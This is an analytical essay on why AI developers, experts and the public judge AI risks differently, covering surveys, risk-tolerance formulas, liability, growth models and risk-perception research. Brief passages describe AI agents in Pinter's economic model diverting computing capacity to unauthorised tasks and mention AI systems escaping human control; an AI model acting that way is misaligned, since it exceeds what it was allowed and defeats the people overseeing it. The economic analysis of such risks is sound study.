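Two people can agree on how risky and how useful an AI application is and still disagree about whether it is good overall, because one of them gives the risk more weight. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time, from AI that carries out medical diagnoses to AI that destroys humanity. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on the risk to themselves, usefulness, and whether the outcome would be good or bad overall. The participants were 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany.

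Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, averaged them for each person, and looked for the formula that best predicted the overall verdict from the other two ratings:

verdict = constant + (risk weight × risk rating) + (benefit weight × benefit rating)

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk rating | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Average benefit rating | 15.3 | −5.2 |
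| Average verdict | −4.0 | −19.7 |
| Constant | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Risk weight | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Benefit weight | 0.623 | 0.703 |

If two members of the public find AI equally useful but one rates its risks ten points higher, the formula predicts that this person's verdict will be 3.6 points lower. Between two experts, the same difference in risk would lower the verdict by only about two points. Experts give benefits about three times as much weight as risks, and the public gives them about twice as much.

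A weight of this kind describes how ratings correlate in a group of people. It doesn't measure risk tolerance, because no one in the study accepted or refused a stated chance of harm. Participants could also have meant different things by "high risk", such as a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster.

The experts' lower risk weight also does little to explain their more favourable verdict. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives a verdict of −20.1, almost exactly what the public's own formula gives, because the experts' lower constant cancels out their lower risk weight. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's formula gives +0.2, a rise of 20 points. About 14 of those points come from the experts' higher benefit ratings and fewer than six from their lower risk ratings. So the verdicts differ mainly because the experts rate the benefits higher, as the other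 surveys suggest.

The difference in risk weights is not very robust either. In an appendix, Brauner and colleagues repeated the calculation across scenarios instead of people, testing whether each group likes a scenario less when it considers it riskier. The risk weights were nearly equal, at −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public, though experts still gave somewhat more weight to benefits (0.795 against 0.710). An expert who is unusually worried about AI may be only slightly more negative about it than other experts, but when experts compare uses of AI, perceived risk lowers their opinion of a use about as much as it lowers the public's.

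The groups' ratings differ by scenario, but only about 25 experts rated each one, so small differences between the groups are not meaningful. Experts considered misuse by criminals (78 for experts against 68 for the public) and AI that knows everything about them (74 against 61) at least as risky as the public did. The two groups rated the risk of AI destroying many jobs almost equally (46 and 49), but experts rated this prospect as slightly useful and the public did not (13 against −14). Self-driving cars produced one of the widest gaps in perceived risk, with a rating of −11 from experts and +36 from the public. The groups differed less over the cars' benefits (55 against 22).

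### Self-driving cars: a tolerance in numbers

Self-driving cars are also a rare case in which researchers have measured the public's tolerance for an AI risk as a number. They can do so because human drivers provide a baseline, and people know roughly what it means for a car to be as safe as one driven by a person. AI advice lacks a comparable baseline because there is no agreed figure for how often human advisers are wrong.

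Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether traffic risks of different frequencies were acceptable. Some respondents judged self-driving vehicles, and others judged vehicles with human drivers. For each kind of vehicle, they fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its frequency, so that each tenfold cut in risk led about the same number of additional people to accept it. They could then calculate how much safer a self-driving vehicle had to be for the same share of people to accept it, by comparing the risks at which the two curves reached that share.

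People would tolerate self-driving vehicles that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. To find them broadly acceptable, half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads. The gap shows how much the results depend on whether researchers ask about tolerable or acceptable risk.

About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If Americans had the same limits and every car drove itself, they would tolerate 8,000 to 10,000 deaths a year but would be content only if the number fell to about 400. A car twice as safe as the average human driver would meet neither limit, although it would save about 20,000 lives a year if it replaced every driver. This is a strong argument against holding out for the stricter standard. But the demand has some rational basis, because the average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. A careful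 driver who is twice as safe as the average would be no safer in such a car.

The study is a limited guide to the gap between developers and the public because it covers one country and has no data on what the engineers who build such cars would accept. The respondents were also judging a hypothetical product, which most of them had never used.

By 2026, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, including San Francisco and Phoenix. These passengers accept the risk to themselves, as they estimate it. Cyclists on the same roads haven't made that choice, so ridership doesn't measure their tolerance. National opinion has shifted only a little. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026. Most of the shift was to the view that AI drives about as well as people, not better, and overall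 Americans still rate it as the worse driver. These answers are estimates of risk, not of how much risk people would tolerate. If Americans' limit is similar to the Chinese one, AI would have to drive much better than people to meet it.

### Whether daily use shows acceptance

People who distrust such surveys can point to how often people use AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use it every day, based on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. They can argue that what people tell pollsters about privacy and jobs means little, and that people tolerate much more risk than they say they do.

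The argument is partly right. For harms that come from a person's own use, such as bad advice or a leaked conversation, regular use is good evidence that the person finds the risk worth taking. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash could have called a doctor instead, but decided that a quick answer was worth the chance of a wrong one. In the same survey, 68% of adults used AI for personal purposes, which employers seldom require.

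Using AI is weaker evidence of accepting its risks when the user misjudges them. Someone who uses a chatbot believing that it keeps no records has not accepted the risk of a leak. Of the daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when Rutgers researchers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right, about the same as the overall average of 48%. If the statements were all true-or-false, random guessing would score about 50% on average.

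Giving up AI would not protect people from most other everyday harms. A woman who deletes her chatbot account is just as likely to get a call from a fraudster using a cloned voice, or to lose her job to AI. Even if she finds these risks intolerable, they give her no reason to stop using AI, because her own use adds almost nothing to them. The marginal-risk defence is stronger for her than for an AI company, since a single user has far less influence over the total risk.

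Some use is also hard to avoid. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it, which suggests that about seven in ten of those users had to. People also meet AI without choosing to, in search results, social media and bank decisions. In the full report by Pew Research Center (2025), 59% of the public felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, as did 46% of experts, and more than half of each group wanted more control. Use that people don't notice can't show that they tolerate AI. Such use may be common, since 79% of the experts believed that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of Americans said they did.

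Daily use of AI doesn't seem to show acceptance, since heavy users are about as worried as other people. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. The Rutgers respondents were volunteers, but a smaller survey with a randomly recruited panel, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had similar results. It compares Americans who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month with those who had not used it at all. All the figures below are from June and July 2026 except the one on medical research, which is from February and March.

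| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Heavy users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Negative for privacy and data security | 69% | 68% |
| Negative for jobs | 57% | 58% |
| Positive for education and skills | 44% | 14% |
| Positive for medical research | 72% | 31% |
| Positive for the United States overall | 29% | 9% |
| Negative for the United States overall | 29% | 54% |

Heavy users of AI expect as much harm to privacy and jobs as people who never use it, but they expect more good from it, much as experts expect more good than the public does. People who expect benefits are presumably quicker to try AI, so this doesn't show that using it makes people see its benefits. Experience may also play a part, though it isn't always good. Among people in the Pew surveys who had used a chatbot, 61% of experts found it very or extremely helpful, compared with only 33% of the public.

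Using a tool is also different from accepting how others use it. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make final decisions without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for medical treatment, and about half did not want AI involved in such decisions at all. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, a study of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree, found that the benefits people saw in AI shaped their attitudes to using it but not to how it should be governed. The heavy users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey fit this pattern, as 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 6% thought it had done too much.

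## Who gains from AI and who bears its risks

AI experts are far more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. This difference can lead people to tolerate different levels of risk even when they face the same danger and agree on how likely it is.

### Equal danger, unequal gains

Applying the formula *B* / (*B* + *H*) to one person's own gains and losses shows how. Someone who gains *b* when all goes well and loses *l* in a catastrophe would accept a risk of at most *b* / (*b* + *l*).

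A developer with *b* = 1 and *l* = 9 would accept a risk of up to 10%. A member of the public with the same loss but a gain of only 0.01 would accept up to 0.11%. The developer's limit is 90 times as high, even though both value their lives equally and may agree about the odds. The whole difference comes from benefit capture, the share of a technology's gains that a particular person or group receives.

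The model also works in dollars. American economists often value a life at about $10 million, based on how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's economic output per person. At that rate, someone who expects AI to be worth $1,000 to them over their lifetime should accept a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000, while someone who expects $500,000 should accept nearly 5%.

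### Losses that fall on other people

Developers also take risks with other people's lives and property. Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company that must decide how much AI to deploy when a security breach could spread to its customers and partners. For every dollar the company loses in a breach, outsiders lose a further *e* dollars, so a planner acting for society would count each dollar of the company's losses as 1 + *e* dollars. The company may deploy less AI than it would if breaches were impossible and still deploy more than is best for society, so a developer's visible caution doesn't prove that it has taken other people's losses into account.

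*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies keep the private gains from their most advanced models but leave the cost of catastrophic risk out of their release decisions. That is too strong for companies that have paused training over safety, but limited liability gives the argument a solid basis. Courts can order a company to pay for the harm it does, but its owners can lose only what they invested. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, according to *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At $10 million per death, Anthropic's entire value would cover damages for about 96,500 deaths.

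Suppose a company worth $965 billion expects to gain $50 billion from releasing a model. The table applies *b* / (*b* + *l*) to disasters of three sizes, and assumes that courts make the company pay as much as it can:

| Disaster | Total damage | Highest acceptable risk, counting the owners' loss | Highest acceptable risk, counting all the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss only | $100 billion | 33% | 33% |
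| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 800 million deaths | $8,000 trillion | 4.9% | 1 in 160,000 |

The owners' limit stops falling at 4.9%, however many people die, because the owners have nothing more to lose. The figures depend on the value assigned to a life, which is lower in most official calculations outside rich countries. But even at $1 million per death, the limit in the bottom right corner would be 1 in 16,000.

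Executives have other reasons to avoid a disaster, including their consciences and the threat of prison, but investors have fewer. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes AI failures as an operational risk that could affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. This is a sensible way to value shares, but it accounts for deaths only through the lawsuits and regulation that follow.

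Employees can also sell their shares before any harm occurs. OpenAI staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, and the company bought back about $7 billion from current and former staff in August 2026, according to 凤凰网. Those who have sold keep the money even if the company later goes bankrupt, unless a disaster also destroys the economy.

### Gains that go to users

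Developers don't keep all the value they create. A student who learns calculus from a free chatbot, for example, gets a benefit that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. If outsiders receive most of the benefits as well as most of the harm, a developer might not be taking too much risk.

This objection succeeds only if the company captures a larger share of the benefits than it bears of the losses, because otherwise its limit is no higher than society's. Suppose the $50 billion in the example is a tenth of the total benefit, so that society gains $500 billion. For a disaster that kills a million people, society's limit rises to 4.8%, almost the same as the company's. For a purely financial loss of $100 billion, society would accept a risk of up to 83%, while the company would accept only 33%, which is too cautious.

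The objection fails for the largest disasters. If 800 million people died, the company would bear about one part in 8,300 of the loss. Its risk limit would still be too high unless it captured less than one part in 8,300 of the benefits, which is hard to believe given these companies' valuations. Users' gains therefore do much more to weaken the case that developers take too much everyday risk than the case that they take too much catastrophic risk.

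Adding up the benefits and harms of AI doesn't show who gains and who loses. A cheaper chatbot does little for a call-centre worker who has lost a job to it, even if the total benefit is larger than the total harm.

### Developers would die too

Limited liability can't protect developers from extinction. They would die along with everyone else, so they may seem to already have the strongest possible reason to be careful.

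They do have a strong reason to protect themselves, but each developer's own death is only one of the deaths. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works this out for two developers racing to deploy advanced AI. Let π be the probability that deployment is safe, *I* the cost of investing and *D* the loss that each developer suffers in a disaster. When the winner takes everything, a developer who fully counts its own loss should deploy only if the prize is worth more than

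(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

For the two developers together, the prize has to be worth more than

(*I* + 2 × (1 − π) × *D*) / π

With no investment cost, a 90% chance of safety and *D* = 9, each developer deploys for a prize of 1, although the two together should wait for a prize of 2. Each developer counts the danger to itself but not the danger to the other.

Counting the rest of the public makes the difference far larger. In a hypothetical town, one developer would gain 1 and 999 other people would each gain 0.01, but all 1,000 would lose 9 in a catastrophe. The town's total gain is 10.99 and its total loss is 9,000, so its limit on acceptable risk is about 0.12%, while the developer's own limit is still 10%.

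However, even slight concern for others would remove most of this gap. If the developer gives the gains and losses of each of 8 billion strangers one eight-millionth of the weight of their own, the strangers together count a thousand times as much as the developer, and the developer's limit falls from 10% to 0.12%. Few people's concern grows in proportion to the number of victims, so real developers may not reason this way. But a developer who does care about strangers and still accepts a 10% risk must think that AI will bring strangers large benefits too. They would then disagree with the public about how much good AI will do, and a fairer division of the profits might not settle that disagreement.

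People can also take too much risk when a danger is shared, because each person adds only a little to it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. As the total diverted capacity grows, so does the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Investors know that the disaster would hurt them, but each treats its probability as fixed because no single investment changes it much. They may therefore build too much AI capacity, in which case a small cut by all of them at once would leave people better off.

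Pinter also constructs an example with the opposite result, in which companies invest too little in AI for devices. If one industry makes devices and another makes software, adding AI capacity in the device industry can make software scarce and raise its price. Useful software work then becomes more rewarding for the AI agents, so they divert less capacity overall. Whether companies invest too much or too little therefore depends on the details of the economy, even when no one accounts for their own effect on the shared risk.

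### How much risk economic growth could justify

The benefits of AI could be enormous, so even a society that counted every death might accept a substantial risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, examines how much risk it might accept. In the paper's simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the usual 2% in the United States, but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it. Everyone shares equally in the growth, so the model leaves out the possibility that some people capture more of the benefits than others.

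In Jones's analysis, society should keep using AI as long as the growth from another year of it is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption of about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, society should use it until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption (10% ÷ 1%). At a 2% annual risk, the limit is five times, which a year of life already exceeds, so society should never start. Jones chose the 1% and 2% risks only as illustrations.

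How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The model represents this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. At a 1% annual risk, the results are:

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
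|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

People who are already well off gain little from a second car or a larger house, but they lose just as many years of life if they die. So the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, the less risk is worth taking for it.

In a second model, society faces a single, immediate risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and AI may also help people live longer. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

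| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the limit on acceptable risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling and Americans are already close to it. Longer lives raise the limit far more. In the model, each future year is worth about 2% less than the one before, half because people are impatient and half because they may have died by then. Halving the death rate cuts this discount to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable and is enough on its own to justify a 25% risk.

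Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on lifespans, because the loss of future generations to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

These high limits depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the limits. Half of the Australians surveyed by Noetel's team refused even a 1% risk in exchange for longer lives, so Jones's model evidently doesn't match the way many people reason.

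### What a fortune is worth

Jones concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because they have more to gain from higher consumption. Successful developers are rich. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion after the company's shares began trading in November, an average of about $44 million each, though the typical employee probably has much less.

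Entering $44 million as *b* and $10 million as *l* gives a limit of 81%, a gamble that hardly anyone would take. The limit is this high because the calculation counts the last million dollars as much as the first. The simple growth model with γ = 2 corrects for this. In that model, the highest risk of death worth taking is 14% for an average American who would gain unlimited wealth from AI, and about 0.16% if AI would raise the same person's consumption by only 1%. Unequal gains therefore still produce a nearly 90-fold gap in the risk worth taking.

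An employee who can already spend $1 million a year, 25 times the average, has much less to gain. Even unlimited further wealth would justify a risk of only about 0.6%. On this reasoning, people who might become rich will accept more risk than people who already are. But money may not be the main attraction. Some developers may want power, the admiration of their colleagues or a place in history, and the value of these may not level off as quickly as the value of money does.

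Some developers also plan to give away much of their wealth, which weakens the suggestion that greed drives their decisions but doesn't necessarily lower the risk they would accept. A founder who intends to spend a billion dollars on malaria prevention may care more about that than about anything they could buy for themselves, and the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. Generosity can therefore increase *b*. It should also increase *l*, since a generous person presumably cares about the people a catastrophe would kill.

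Companies could also narrow the gap by giving the public a larger share of the gains from AI. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and that OpenAI is exploring ways to share its profits. At the May valuation, 5% of Anthropic is worth about $48 billion, or $6 for each person in the world. If a life is valued at $10 million, $6 justifies a risk of death of about 1 in 1.7 million. The fund could do a great deal of good if it spent the money on people in need, but it is far too small to give most people a financial reason to accept even a 0.1% risk of death.

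### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Experts also think that the people most exposed to AI's risks differ from those best placed to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, asked about this in the same survey that produced their estimates of catastrophe. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their answers between rounds, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

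For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the highest level, "catastrophic", covered less tangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this for a world without further AI-specific measures, and again for one in which organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective ones. For four of the five risks with the highest expected severity, the average chances of catastrophe within five years were:

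| Risk | No further measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts' probability estimates for all 24 risks in the study stayed above 5% even with practical measures in place. These estimates are probably too high to use as forecasts of mass death. An expert thinking only of a $100 billion loss could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. A million deaths would be a hundred times as costly, at $10 million per life. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

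The experts then rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. AI users and people affected by AI decisions usually scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but the affected people scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability. They scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Companies that provide computing power and data were rated among the least vulnerable, with a typical score of 2.

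MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that this mismatch misaligns incentives. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will suffer the harm. They point out that airline passengers are also more vulnerable to crashes than the engineers who prevent them, but that aviation compensates with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. AI has few such rules so far.

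The ratings support the claim that risk and control fall to different groups, but they don't show how large the imbalance is. Vulnerability scores for developers and users differed by only about one point out of five, and the developers' score came mostly from lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation, which are hardly comparable to losing a job or a life. The experts also didn't rate how much each group stood to gain. The definition of responsibility combined causing harm, being able to prevent it and having a duty to prevent it, so a high score could mean any of the three.

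### Whether money changes people's judgments

There is little direct evidence that financial stakes affect how developers judge risk. No published study appears to compare AI employees' pay or shareholdings with their risk estimates or with the risk they would accept. Individual cases support different conclusions. Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, but Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10% while still working there. A better test would follow the same employees over time and check whether they lowered their risk estimates when the share price rose for reasons unrelated to safety.

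Studies that compare experts by employer are the nearest substitute. McClain and colleagues found that university and company experts differed by 21 percentage points in their confidence in AI companies, but by only eight points in their confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI (56% of university experts lacked confidence, against 48% of company experts). If company experts were simply more optimistic in general, the two gaps should have been closer in size. Loyalty to their own industry could explain the pattern, but so could better knowledge of what companies do about safety.

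*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked 111 experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so their difference from the academics could easily be chance. The industry group was also less inclined than the academics to say that safety work wastes time. The safety researchers differ much more clearly from both groups, but they have a professional stake too, because their field would shrink if the danger turned out to be small.

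The best evidence that experts' views of risk depend on their employers comes from toxicology. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil reports a survey in which American toxicologists working for industry considered chemicals less harmful than toxicologists in universities and government did. The industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general can predict effects on human health. But when a test indicated that a chemical caused cancer, a finding that is bad for chemical companies, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to people.

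Later surveys found similar differences elsewhere. *Evaluating chemical risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1997) found that British toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes towards chemicals than those in academia. *Intuitive Toxicology II* linked Canadian toxicologists' technical judgments to their employer, gender and worldview. These surveys measured what toxicologists believed about danger, not how much danger they would accept, and did not record salaries or shareholdings. Employers may change what people believe, but people who already think chemicals are safe are also more likely to work for companies that make them.

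## How choice, dread, familiarity and selection shape the judgment

A gap in risk tolerance could come from money and employers, but also from AI developers having grown used to the technology or feeling that they chose its risks. Researchers have studied how choice, fear and familiarity affect judgments of risk for more than 50 years, but mostly for hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides.

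### Chosen and imposed risks

People seem to accept much less risk when it is imposed, meaning they did not choose it and can't easily avoid it, than when they take it on themselves. The best-known estimate of the difference comes from the American engineer Chauncey Starr, who argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society finds, by trial and error, an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, accident records show how much risk people accept.

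Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure and the yearly dollar benefit per person for several activities, then plotted one against the other. Chosen activities such as hunting and skiing fell along one curve, and imposed risks such as those of electric power fell along another. At the same level of benefit, people seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they had chosen as from imposed ones. The accepted risk also rose with about the third power of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the accepted risk.

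If the first ratio held for AI, someone who would accept a 1% chance of death from a project they chose to join would accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance from one that others imposed on them. A gap that large would easily explain why developers and the public disagree.

Starr's data do not support a constant ratio of 1,000 between the two curves. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with his own figures. His curve for imposed risks had only four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and he had placed the last one arbitrarily because earthquakes and floods have no benefit. Without that point, the best-fitting curve for imposed risks rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while the curve for chosen risks rose with the power 1.8. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between them depends on the benefit.

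One doubtful number can also change the result. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave about $100. If accepted risk rises with the third power of the benefit, cutting the benefit of electricity tenfold implies that people accept 1,000 times as much imposed risk for a given benefit. For electricity, the correction is as large as the whole gap Starr found.

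Another weakness of accident records is that they show how many people died but not what people believed about the danger at the time. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the ability to avoid a risk affect whether people accept it. They doubted only that anyone could derive a fixed ratio from such data.

Starr's method would work even less well for catastrophic AI risk, because society can't learn by trial and error if the first error kills everyone.

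It is also unclear whether developers choose the risk of an AI catastrophe the way a skier chooses the risk of an avalanche. A skier can avoid avalanches by giving up skiing, but a developer who resigns is just as exposed to an AI catastrophe. In this sense, the risk is imposed on almost everyone. But some developers can influence how large the risk is, and people may find a danger more acceptable when they feel they control it than when someone else does.

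### Replacing accident records with questionnaires

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the simpler method of asking people what risks they would accept. They surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought current risks were too high. This contradicts Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with, at least for this small and politically active group.

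The members saw little connection between the current risks of the 30 items and their benefits. But they thought the more beneficial items should be allowed to be riskier. Starr was therefore probably right that people accept more risk for a larger benefit, even though existing risks do not show how much more.

They also rated each item on nine traits. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists these as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm appears, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how much control people have over it, how new it is, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, how much dread it causes, and how severe the consequences are.

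*Rating the Risks* compares risk experts with three groups of lay people: League members, students and members of a community club. Everyone gave the least risky of the 30 items a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item 20 times as risky got 200. The experts' scores closely followed each item's annual deaths. Lay people's scores followed deaths only moderately, but the researchers could predict those scores almost perfectly by combining ratings of dread and lethality with people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years.

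All four groups, including the experts, gave the traits similar average ratings, and nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. But the experts' risk scores were unrelated to these traits. Experts judged something risky if it killed many people in an average year, while lay people also considered whether it could kill many people at once and whether they could do anything about it.

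A similar misunderstanding could easily arise over AI. If a developer calls current models low-risk because they have caused few deaths, and a member of the public calls them dangerous, the two may still agree on all the facts.

Some of the disagreement about nuclear power, however, was about facts. Nearly 40% of the respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. An official reactor safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to one against it in any year. People who dread a technology can therefore estimate its risk as higher as well as tolerate less risk from it, and a dread rating alone doesn't show which of these makes them object.

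*Rating the Risks* also found that people usually considered voluntary risks well known and controllable. Even if Starr's gap were real, part of it might come from familiarity or control rather than choice.

### Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity

Many of the nine traits rise and fall together, so researchers can use factor analysis to reduce them to a few underlying factors. In an influential 1987 paper, Slovic mapped hazards by two such factors. The first, dread, combines severe consequences, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. The second, usually called "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood. Slovic found that the more dread a hazard caused, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Researchers have repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed, but later work includes it less often.

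Later evidence supports the role of dread more strongly than that of unfamiliarity. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. The nine traits together predicted about 82% of the variation in the sources' average risk ratings. A factor resembling dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second factor only partly matched Slovic's unfamiliarity factor, and it explained little more of the variation in the traits than the third, fourth or fifth.

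These results explain why people consider one hazard riskier than another, but not why two people disagree about the same hazard. Hussain and colleagues averaged the ratings for each source of risk, which removes differences between individuals. To explain a gap between developers and the public, researchers would have to show that the two groups give AI different scores for dread or unfamiliarity, or that they score it alike but weight those scores differently.

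### Where AI falls on the map

Generative AI was the only one of seven digital hazards to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025). The study surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology (IT). They rated generative AI as the least familiar and most uncertain of the hazards, which also included malware, phishing and identity theft.

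Yet the same workers gave generative AI and internet browsing the lowest ratings for overall risk. Malware and stolen passwords scored close to the maximum, although the workers dreaded them only moderately. Perceived risk rose with dread for every hazard but had little connection with unfamiliarity. The novelty of AI does not seem to have made it look especially risky to these workers.

Carbone and colleagues described generative AI as software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or video, so the ratings mainly concern everyday risk. An AI system that escapes human control would probably cause much more dread, because the harm could be fatal, worldwide and impossible to avoid. Even experts disagree about how it would happen, so it should also score high on the second factor. The Italian ratings are therefore a poor guide to how people judge catastrophic risk.

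The survey also suggests one way technical skill could make people feel safer than they are. Both groups of workers thought they were less at risk from cyber threats than people of the same age with the same IT expertise, and IT workers believed this more strongly. As a group, they can't be safer than similar people unless those surveyed were unusually careful. IT workers did report taking more precautions, which may justify some of their confidence. But beliefs about one's own cyber risk are very different from beliefs about humanity's survival, and these workers were not AI developers.

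### Why experts often judge risks lower

Experts who understand how a hazard works may have good reasons to worry less about it. The surveys that compared toxicologists by employer also found that toxicologists generally judged chemical risks to be lower than the public did, partly because they paid much more attention to the dose. Many lay people thought any exposure to a harmful chemical was dangerous, while toxicologists know that a small enough amount of most poisons does little harm.

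Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because toxicologists in industry judged the risks to be even lower than university toxicologists with similar training did. Values may also play a part. Brauner and colleagues cite a comparison of 375 lay people and 46 experts on nanotechnology, in which differences in perceived risk reflected value judgments as well as gaps in knowledge, and research on nuclear waste that reached a similar conclusion.

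Some of the difference may also be unrelated to expertise. In a 2001 review of nine comparisons, Gene Rowe and George Wright argued that the evidence that experts and the public judge risk differently was weaker than most researchers assumed. The early studies had methodological flaws, and the later ones often compared groups that also differed in gender, education or other traits known to affect judgments of risk. A panel of experts made up mostly of well-paid men may give lower ratings than the public even on subjects outside its expertise.

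Experts don't always worry less than the public. Brauner and colleagues note that health experts consider smoking and obesity more serious than the public does, and that experts and the public often agree about hurricanes where hurricanes are common.

If values cause much of the disagreement, explaining the odds to the public will do little to end it. *Science, Values, & Risk* describes a rush to improve risk communication that began in the mid-1980s and had a few local successes but didn't stop the major conflicts. AI developers who expect public opposition to fade once people understand the technology may be disappointed.

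### Two kinds of familiarity

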